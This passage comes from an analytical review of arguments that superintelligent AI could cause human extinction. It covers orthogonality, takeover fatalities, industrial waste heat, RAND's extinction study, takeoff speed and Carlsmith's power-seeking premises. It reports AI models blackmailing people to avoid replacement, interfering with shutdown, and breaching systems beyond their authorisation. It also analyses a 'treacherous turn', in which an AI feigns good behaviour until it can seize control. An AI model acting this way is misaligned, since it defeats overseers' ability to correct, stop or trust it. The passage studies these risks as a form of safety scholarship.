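The doubt about instrumental intelligence comes from existing game-playing programs. A chess program can beat any human but threatens no one, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account that electricity, computers and its opponents' lives affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles are worth fighting. In their view, a machine that can reason like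 the general should also be able to judge whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary superintelligence that plays Go. People who fear such a machine assume it could work out that bribing its opponent would help it win, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet the same people assume it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume the machine could reach the first three conclusions but not the last.

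The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think all of these thoughts, but distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it. Anyone can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but more intelligence makes a person less likely to believe it. For an agent that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", so the claim that something matters more than winning is false by its standard.

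Häggström also argues that reflecting on a goal requires some standard for judging it. If someone asks a paperclip-making AI whether it should protect ecosystems instead, it will judge both options by how many paperclips they lead to, because making paperclips is still its goal while it decides. It will therefore usually keep that goal. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopts a new goal. The first AI would then change its goal to save the paperclips.

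On this account, even the general's kind of thinking is instrumental. A chess machine that starts to consider its electricity supply is thinking about more than the board, but it does so to win at chess and needs no higher purpose. This seems a good answer to the doubt in the table's second row.

Müller and Cannon also rely on a very strong reading of orthogonality. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of their paper, they wrote that they take the thesis to mean that a system cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A commenter answered that an agent can consider such a question without being motivated by it. Bostrom's formulation requires only this weaker claim. Another commenter brought up AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for an extremely intelligent program that would never change its goal, though it would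 need far too much computing power to run. The objection was that the program cannot reason about goals at all. But if such a program could outwit humanity, its inability to reflect would not make it safe.

Humans provide evidence for both sides. Müller and Cannon are right that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revisions. But a participant in the discussion pointed out that intelligent people have devoted their lives to goals as different as proving theorems, reaching Nirvana and killing those they considered inferior. Another participant imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent but remain just as nationalistic, because each prefers a country because of history, not logic.

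Häggström admits a weakness in the reply: it assumes that an AI has a stable final goal by which it judges everything else, which is part of what he is trying to defend. He doubts that people have such goals, and suggests that human flexibility comes from confusion about what we want. An AI trained on human writing might be confused in the same way, and nobody can be sure what it would conclude on reflection.

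Häggström argues that intelligence alone would make an AI safe only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent that knows it will act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Chalmers wrote in 2010 that greater intelligence might bring better values on a view like Immanuel Kant's, in which morality follows from reason, but need not if Hume was right. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine could see what is right and not care, but they think that anyone who relies on this possibility needs to argue for it.

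Even a perfectly moral machine might not spare humanity. Häggström cites a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers what would follow if the true morality were to maximize pleasure. A machine that followed this morality would have reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

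Müller and Cannon's objection does not show that the argument is invalid, because a system able to reflect on its goals might keep them or replace them with others just as dangerous. It might also reflect too late. One participant in the discussion imagined a machine that concludes, thirty million years after destroying all life, that Go doesn't matter. But orthogonality establishes at most that an intelligent system could keep a harmful goal, and the objection shows that the extinction argument is incomplete without a reason to think this probable.

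### Evidence from AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Even AI systems far too weak to overpower humanity can be tested for harmful behavior that nobody asked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 AI models from several companies access to email at imaginary firms. Models from every company sometimes committed blackmail or other harmful acts when they learned that someone planned to replace them or that their goals conflicted with the firm's. This looks like instrumental convergence, since a system that has been replaced cannot pursue its goal. Yet many of the models also committed blackmail when told that their replacement would pursue the same goal, which meant the goal did not depend on their survival. They may have been imitating how people or fictional machines behave under threat. Such imitation could be just as dangerous, but it is not the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom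 described.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions. Some of the resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction took priority, because an AI with a settled aim of staying on should have been less sensitive to wording.

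Several incidents in 2026 happened outside simulations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that other OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

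The Hugging Face case fits instrumental convergence best. METR investigated it and concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. An agent that aims for a high score benefits from knowing how the scoring works, so it could cross a boundary to find out without any malice. About 700 agents joined in, so this was not one faulty system. The breaches at Anthropic are weaker evidence of unintended goals, because an agent told to attack a practice target may attack a real one by mistake.

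None of these incidents required a lasting goal of gaining power, since an agent may break a rule to finish its current task without having any longer-term plans. People also discovered what the agents had done and could still pause or stop them. The incidents therefore support Omohundro's claim that harmful tendencies can appear unless designers counteract them, but they provide little evidence about how hard this would be in a superintelligence. Greater ability does not seem to have solved the problem so far. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by The Next Web in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the company's less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off some of Astra's safeguards, and two models are too few to establish a trend. A more intelligent system would understand its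 operators' intentions better, but it would also be more capable of hiding its actions from them.

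## How human and other life could end without a human attacker

A superintelligent system could act against human interests without killing anyone. It might ignore instructions, take over the world's computers or run the economy for its own purposes. Anyone who argues that such a system could cause human extinction therefore has to explain why it would end human life without being told to, and how it could do so.

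### Five outcomes that warnings often merge

People who warn about AI often use one word for several outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who talk about "doom" mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* quotes two appeals from 2023 that differ in the same way. An open letter in March asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, and a statement in May called for work to reduce the risk of extinction. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* seems to link the two outcomes, expecting that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct".

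The table separates five outcomes and lists what each requires.

| Outcome | What it means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People cannot reliably stop or correct AI systems | The systems have aims of their own and can evade correction |
| Permanent loss of power | People never regain control | The systems can keep their lead and run without human help |
| Death of most people | Billions die | Killing helps the systems win, or their activities destroy what people live on |
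| Human extinction | Nobody survives | The cause reaches every group of people, and no powerful system keeps any of them alive |
| Destruction of the biosphere | Most other species die too | The cause harms living things in general |

These outcomes don't have to happen in order. A failed attempt to seize power could kill billions and leave the survivors in charge, and a few people could survive in shelters after the biosphere was gone.

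The singularity argument most directly supports the conclusion that humanity would permanently lose power. If a superintelligence can overpower humanity and has reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, it has reasons to take control and keep it. But it could do so without caring whether people survived in places it didn't need. The extinction argument's fourth premise is the stronger claim that the system's goals leave no room for living people.

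In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems that defy their developers' intentions take over, about half of all living people will die on average, with a 25% chance that nobody will survive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures deserve little weight. But his position is coherent, so someone could think an AI takeover likely and extinction unlikely.

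### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the much stronger view that extinction is the expected result of building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

Soares argued on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so the systems do things nobody asked for, and developers have very little ability to make them care about anything good. According to Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book treats loss of control as the default outcome. A superintelligence would then pursue goals that nobody had chosen. It would have little use for people because humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem", according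 to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 5*. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources in pursuit of some end and wipe out humanity in the process.

They also argue that people would get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. In his review of the book, Steven Adler compares this to space travel. Engineers can try again after a failed landing sets them back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone who might learn from it.

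The book's title sounds more certain than its authors are. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save him. The authors still think the probability of death is very high. In *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic reviewer accepts the thesis but would put "probably" before "dies".

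Their case requires a system that is indifferent, or nearly indifferent, to people. Imperfect goals are not enough, since a system with such goals might treat people badly but still keep them alive. In an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two main reasons why a completely indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone.

One reason a superintelligence might kill people is that they could become a threat to it. Humans might be helpless against it themselves, but having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a serious rival. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. A commenter replied that a very advanced system could assign several AI guards to each human. It could also take the chip factories, without which nobody could build a rival.

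Humans pose a greater threat to a weaker AI system, which might lose a conflict with them. To win, it might kill many people or threaten to. But it would probably still need human workers to keep it running, so killing everyone would be self-defeating. Fear of humans therefore seems a better explanation for mass death than for extinction.

Soares's other reason is that people, and everything they live on, are useful material. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". An indifferent system would take the energy in plants and animals if it was worth more than the effort of collecting it. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that figure is right, burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as ten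 days of sunlight, which is a weak motive for a system that expects to run for a long time.

The Sun offers far more energy. An indifferent system could surround it with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and the Earth would freeze in the dark. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the by-products of industrial growth would be much more likely to make the Earth uninhabitable, long before anyone could build a Dyson sphere.

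### How industry could overheat the Earth

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This heat matters little today. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that human energy use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts. But waste heat grows with energy use, even if none of the energy comes from fossil fuels.

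The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and stays at a steady temperature by radiating the same amount back into space. If industry adds Q watts, the planet has to warm until it radiates Q watts more. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so at today's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C):

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

For example, nine doublings of energy use raise Q to 0.04 × 2⁹, or about 20 watts, and the formula then gives about 6°C of warming. The table compares two growth rates. The first is 2% a year, roughly the average since 1800. The second is a doubling every two and a half years, the rate for the self-copying factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of an industrial explosion.

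| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming | Time at 2% a year | Time if use doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4°C | 175 years | 13 years |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C | 315 years | 23 years |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C | 350 years | 25 years |
| 12 | 164 | 40°C | 420 years | 30 years |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C could cause biodiversity to collapse globally, and a rise of 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could start to lose much of its liquid water. The formula leaves out any further warming from changes in the atmosphere, so these levels of energy use might heat the Earth more than the table shows.

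Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if energy use grows by 15% a year, waste heat will bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They take the growth rate from the electricity demand of AI data centres and apply it to all the energy humanity uses, although AI accounted for only 1.5% of electricity in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew at 15% a year, the surface would reach that temperature at least 28 years later. This delay is surprisingly small for such a large error in the starting point, because growth compounds.

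More efficient machines would only briefly delay warming from waste heat. If they produced a tenth as much heat for the same output, energy use that doubled every two and a half years would cancel the improvement in about eight years. Solar power would help more, because much of the sunlight that panels collect would have heated the Earth anyway. But perfect panels covering the whole planet would leave no light for plants and, by Balbi and Lingam's figures, would warm the Earth by about 27°C.

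All of this could happen as a side effect, without anyone wanting it. But people would notice the temperature rising for years and try to stop it, so it could happen only if they had already lost control of industry. The AI systems in control would also have reasons to limit the heat, since computers need cooling, and they could move industry into space. They might not do either soon enough to save humans, because chips can work at temperatures that would kill a person.

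### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND published a study of how an AI system might deliberately cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by examining how an AI could use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change against humanity. They did not ask whether an AI would want to do so, and they counted only the death of every human as extinction.

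Human extinction is a demanding standard. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's population would still leave about 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

The team concluded that even a war using every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate, so their hypothesis did not fully hold. Causing extinction in either way would be immensely difficult. For example, some communities would isolate themselves during a pandemic, and an attempt to alter the climate would have to escape international monitoring.

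Vermeer lists four things that an AI system would need:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that could cause it;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going after human society has collapsed.

His team thought the attempt would fail if any of these four was missing, but that someone might create a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

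The study is good evidence against the idea that any AI system clever enough to cause a disaster could also cause human extinction. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence with its own industry and technology that people do not yet have. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but his team examined only deliberate attacks. A system could overheat the planet without aiming to cause extinction, and a system that already controlled the world would not need to hide.

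Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also objects that once people had permanently lost control, an AI system could take as long as it needed, so scattered survivors would be much less of an obstacle than in a single attack. This seems right if the system's control is complete. But survivors would also be less of a threat to a system that expected to stay in control for ever, so it would have less reason to hunt them down.

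In RAND's scenarios the AI chooses to cause extinction, so they are AI attacks rather than weaponisation, even if people built the weapons. RAND also ran a 2025 exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

Real cases might be harder to classify. Suppose a government gives an AI system weapons to win a war, and the system goes on killing after its commanders tell it to stop. People would have chosen only the first deaths. An AI might also get people to help without telling them the purpose, or order some people to kill others. Keeping AI systems away from weapons would reduce the danger in all these cases, but not the danger from waste heat.

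### Whether a superintelligence would spare people

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a superintelligence would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of sunlight for people it did not care about. He is replying to some people who want AI to develop faster, who argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no need of the Earth. The Earth receives only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. Giving up that share would be like a man with $170 billion giving away $77, but a billionaire does not give $77 to everyone who would like it.

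This is a good answer to an argument based only on size. Yudkowsky adds that a system that did care about people would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The dispute is therefore about whether a superintelligence would have any reason to keep people alive.

Christiano thinks even a very weak reason could be enough for an AI to spare people. He estimates that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly delay it, perhaps by a month, while industry grew in a way that kept the Earth habitable. For a system with ten billion years ahead of it, a month is less than a hundred-billionth of that time.

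Christiano thinks a superintelligence might well care enough about humans to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods they doubt exist, and other aims. An AI might similarly care a little about the civilisation that created it. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than to 99%.

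Soares answered that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as making it completely safe. It might also care about something that resembles people rather than actual people. As a milder example, humans are fond of dogs but have bred some of them into shapes that make breathing difficult. A superintelligence that liked humans might replace them with something it liked better.

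Neither side has strong evidence. Christiano reasons from humans, whose concern for others came from evolution and upbringing. AI systems have had neither, but developers train them on human writing, which is full of concern for other people. It would therefore be surprising if anyone could be almost certain that AI systems would keep none of that concern. Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, while a commenter who accepted the general reasoning put it at no more than 10 to 15%.

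Greenblatt also thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. An impatient system might value everything 1% less for each month it had to wait. With a month's delay, it would then lose a hundredth of what it wanted instead of a hundred-billionth. A system might also never act on such a minor aim, as human organisations often fail to do things that require few resources but are unimportant to them.

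Competition between AI systems could be a more serious problem. If several were racing to expand, a system that delayed by a month might lose most of its share of the resources, even though the total would hardly change. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares expects one system to get far enough ahead to prevent a long fight, which would remove that danger but leave people dependent on that system's goals.

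### Whether it would trade with them

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if they had something to sell. According to the principle of comparative advantage, a country can gain from trade with another that is worse at producing everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well. This principle might seem to guarantee people a place in an economy run by superintelligences.

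Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both sides survive and keep their land. Suppose a field feeds a farmer whose work is worth 10 units a year to an AI system, while solar panels on the same field would power machines that produce 1,000. The system would gain something by trading with the farmer, but far more by taking the field. Horses were still useful after the invention of the car, yet their numbers fell sharply because many were no longer worth the cost of feeding.

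*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* points out that very unequal species can benefit from each other, as humans and bees do. But people keep bees partly because they have no cheaper way to pollinate crops and make honey. Soares similarly thinks the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learned to grow good meat. A superintelligence that could build something more useful than a human worker would have no economic reason to keep the worker.

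People could still have value to an AI as a record of something rare, or as something to trade. Greenblatt considers the possibility that an AI would keep humans alive because it might later meet aliens willing to pay for their survival. Soares finds it plausible that an AI might store people's brains to sell to such aliens, but the people would have to die first. *Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, argues that destroying the biosphere and restoring it later might take more resources than leaving it alone.

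### Animals and other life

Some arguments for sparing people do not extend to other species. An AI system trained on human writing might come to care about the people who made it but not about frogs. Greenblatt notes that a very weak motive might lead a system to keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, because a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains would take even fewer. But he thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the system's eventual resources, so a system that cared a little about nature could do it.

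How much life would die depends on the cause. If a system killed people because they were a threat, it would have no similar reason to kill elephants or ants, which cannot build a rival system. Many wild species might do better without people, who have taken much of their habitat. Farm animals would do much worse, since billions of them depend on people for food and water.

If people died because industry used up the land or overheated the planet, most animals and plants would die too. Microbes that live in hot springs and deep rock might survive warming that killed every mammal. Ending all life on Earth would probably take something as drastic as taking the planet apart for its materials.

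In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares sympathise with people who reject prejudice against other kinds of minds. Some of these people may hope that intelligent machines with experiences and lives worth living would make up for these losses, but Yudkowsky and Soares believe that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin that hope too. A superintelligence with no interest in experience would have no reason to prefer machines that could enjoy their existence, and its goals could lead it to fill the solar system with machines that feel nothing.

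## How much the danger depends on speed

Only the second of the five premises in the argument for extinction requires explosive AI progress. Speed also affects the fifth, because it determines how long people have to notice and correct a problem. Someone who rejects the singularity thesis still has to consider what AI systems would do if they overtook people slowly.

### How speed could add to the danger

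Ord lists several ways recursive self-improvement could make AI more dangerous. One is that capabilities might advance faster than the things that keep AI safe, such as safety research, discussion inside companies and public understanding.

Safety research would keep up with faster AI progress if AI sped it up just as much. But some safety work consists of deciding what a system may do and whether to trust it, and people may be unwilling to leave those decisions to AI. Suppose that making the next generation of AI safe takes five years of work at today's pace, and that AI can do four-fifths of the work ten times as fast. That part then takes 0.4 years and the rest still takes one year, for a total of 1.4 years. If AI capabilities advance ten times as fast, five years' worth of progress takes six months, and the safety work finishes almost 11 months late.

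Governments would also struggle to keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid progress to force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as those about new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. If progress were ten times as fast, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of change at the current pace.

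Rapid progress could also prevent people from learning from weaker systems. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI would take three years to go from being able to cause serious trouble to being able to overpower humanity, and that a company releases a new model every four months. People could study what went wrong with each of the nine or so models released in between. If progress were ten times as fast but releases were no more frequent, the transition would take less than four months, and there might be no model in between. Companies could reduce this danger by testing unfinished models more often, but the public would have little chance to learn from those models.

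A faster loop also widens the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind. If the leader's system turned out to be hostile, nobody else would have AI capable enough to expose or resist it. But slower progress carries its own risk, because it gives more developers time to catch up. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that the more organisations can build dangerous systems, the likelier it is that one of them will be careless. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% with two developers and 64% with twenty.

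Ord also lists the possibility that one AI system with harmful goals deliberately corrupts all its successors, perhaps by altering their training data or the tests they have to pass. An AI that built its successors slowly could do this too, but people would have more time to inspect its work.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), includes an objection by the legal scholar Peter Salib. An AI might avoid improving itself because, like its makers, it could not be sure of controlling the goals of the system it created. If it is very hard to give a more intelligent system the right goals, an AI that understood this would have a reason not to start an intelligence explosion.

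### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls the moment when an AI system that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop pretending the "treacherous turn". In *Superintelligence*, he imagines a period in which people learn from accidents with robots and driverless vehicles that smarter systems are safer. This holds for years, until a system becomes intelligent enough to see that behaving well is the best way to win its makers' trust. From then on, they can learn nothing about its goals from its good behaviour.

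An AI system can turn against people suddenly even if its abilities improve slowly. Suppose it values the resources people let it use at 20 and control of everything at 100, and expects to get nothing if it tries to take control and fails. It gains by trying only if its chance of success is above 20%. It would cooperate as fully at 19% as at 1%, but at 21% it would try to take control, although its abilities had hardly changed since 19%.

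Such a system would need to judge its chances well, because one that overestimated them would attack too early and fail, which would give people a warning. Slow progress leaves more time for systems to appear that want power but are bad at judging when they can take it. But Carlsmith notes that this stage could be very short, or might never occur, because a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the risk of being caught. The system would also need to know whether it was in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats this kind of awareness as a separate claim when it restates Carlsmith's premises.

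Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean early failures that people can still correct. His examples include AI systems that lie to people, break out of contained environments or get access to resources without permission. The break-ins of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face, fit this description closely, which is evidence against the idea that the first sign of trouble will be a catastrophe.

He gives several reasons why warnings may not be enough. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. For example, developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so the number of incidents could fall even if the systems' goals were no better. A year without incidents after 2026 would therefore be hard to interpret.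 Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about the danger in the 1980s, but emissions kept rising.

### Whether the first attempt has to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence does not depend on deceit, since an honest system could also fail when its circumstances change. Bales and colleagues describe a program that learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game. It also learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Tests with monsters present would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, tests on a system too weak to overpower humanity cannot fully reproduce the situation of a system strong enough to do so.

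In her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this part of the case relies on a sudden jump in ability. She argued that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from each system before they build the next. Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, thinks more generally that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice the danger well before it becomes catastrophic.

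Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the important distinction is whether a system could kill everyone. Even if progress is smooth, there will be a first system that could, and the methods for controlling it will have been tried only on systems without that ability. They expect AI to become much more intelligent quickly, but they do not think their conclusion depends on this.

The reply is correct about the line, but speed still matters. With gradual progress, the last safe system would closely resemble the first dangerous one, so tests on it would be better evidence. The first dangerous system might also face other AI systems almost as capable as it is. A treacherous turn could make the test evidence worthless, since two systems of nearly equal ability can behave very differently, but any rivals would still be there after the system turned.

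### Three views of takeoff

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* how fast takeoff would be and whether it would happen in one place. Yudkowsky expected one project, possibly a small one, to find the right design and build a system that would improve itself until nobody could stop it. He thought this could happen in weeks or less, while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

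Hanson doubted that any single insight would matter so much. He thought capable AI would need a great many separate improvements, made by many firms that copied and traded with one another, so that no project could outgrow the rest of the world. But he still expected growth to be fast. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed and about every fifteen years in the industrial age, and intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time to between a week and a month.

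In 2018, Christiano proposed a way to judge the speed of takeoff from economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world in a year, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to make money. Even in a slow takeoff, output would grow by about 19% a year over those four years, compared with roughly 3% today.

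These views differ in how much warning people would get and how much chance they would have to correct mistakes. A jump like the one Yudkowsky described would give outsiders almost no warning, so safety would depend almost entirely on precautions the project had already taken. In Hanson's version, everyone would see the change coming, and competing firms and their AI systems could restrain one another. But if output doubled every month, it would double 48 times between elections held four years apart, and people could hardly supervise it through their present institutions. In Christiano's version, people would have years of visible change in which to correct mistakes, although by the end they might depend on AI for almost everything.

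AI development up to 2026 looks less local than Yudkowsky's picture. The leading systems need enormous data centres, several companies build models of similar ability, and people use these models widely long before any of them is superintelligent. This is evidence against a small, obscure project overtaking the world. It is weaker evidence against a later jump in ability, because AI may not yet have reached the level at which he expected one.

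The signal that Christiano described has not appeared either, since world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. But AI could speed up AI research much sooner than it speeds up farming or construction, so a software explosion might begin before any sign of it appeared in economic statistics. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this had not happened by September 2026.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking

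Carlsmith distinguishes five things that people mean by a dramatic takeoff: very fast progress, progress much faster than past trends predict, progress that leaves one group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that keeps improving itself. His argument assumes none of them. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

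| Premise | Probability | Probability of all premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
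| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

The first premise rests mainly on forecasts of AI progress. For the second, Carlsmith argues that planning and understanding the world are useful for many tasks, though he accepts that collections of narrower systems might do most of them. He compares the temptation to use systems with these abilities to having a laboratory of chimpanzees cleverer than people. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic, somebody would ask them to, even if they were known to want power.

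Carlsmith was much less sure of the third premise. Developers might remove most of the dangerous tendencies by strongly penalising any power-seeking they see in training, and a system that looked dangerous would attract few users. For the fourth premise to be true, companies and governments would have to make a very damaging mistake after several warnings. He thought this fairly likely if the first three premises were true, because developers differ so much in how careful they are and those who take risks put pressure on the rest.

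Speed affects the fifth premise most. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the loss of all human power. To go from causing that damage to taking all human power, AI systems would need money, computing power, machines and people willing to help, and they would face defenders with AI of their own. Carlsmith also points out that people have held back from using some technologies, such as human cloning, and used less nuclear power after accidents. Rapid progress would leave less time for such a reaction. Slow progress might still end badly if safer systems were more expensive or less capable, because cautious developers would then fall behind.

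Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable, and that low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The figures are most useful for finding where people disagree. Even proof that powerful AI is coming, which would make the first two premises certain, would raise the total only to about 10% if his other figures stayed the same.

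His sixth premise concerns the loss of humanity's potential, which people could lose without dying, so his conclusion is weaker than extinction.

Bales and colleagues also separate the argument about power-seeking from the singularity hypothesis. They treat a singularity as only "one reason" to expect AI systems capable enough to take power. Many less capable systems could take power if they cooperated, or people could hand it over voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones.

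The word "singularity" can make it harder to see that the danger of AI is a separate question from how fast it develops. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Müller and Cannon call the first premise of their argument the "Singularity Claim", although it could be true of a system that took a century to develop.

Bales and colleagues present the power-seeking argument as plausible, but not as proven or very probable. In an abstract for MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini reconsiders the argument after philosophers' recent criticisms of its foundations and concludes that there is "still cause for serious concern".

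### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that requires neither a sudden jump in ability nor a coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power. It first explains why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to work and pay taxes, so they have to provide for people to some extent. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

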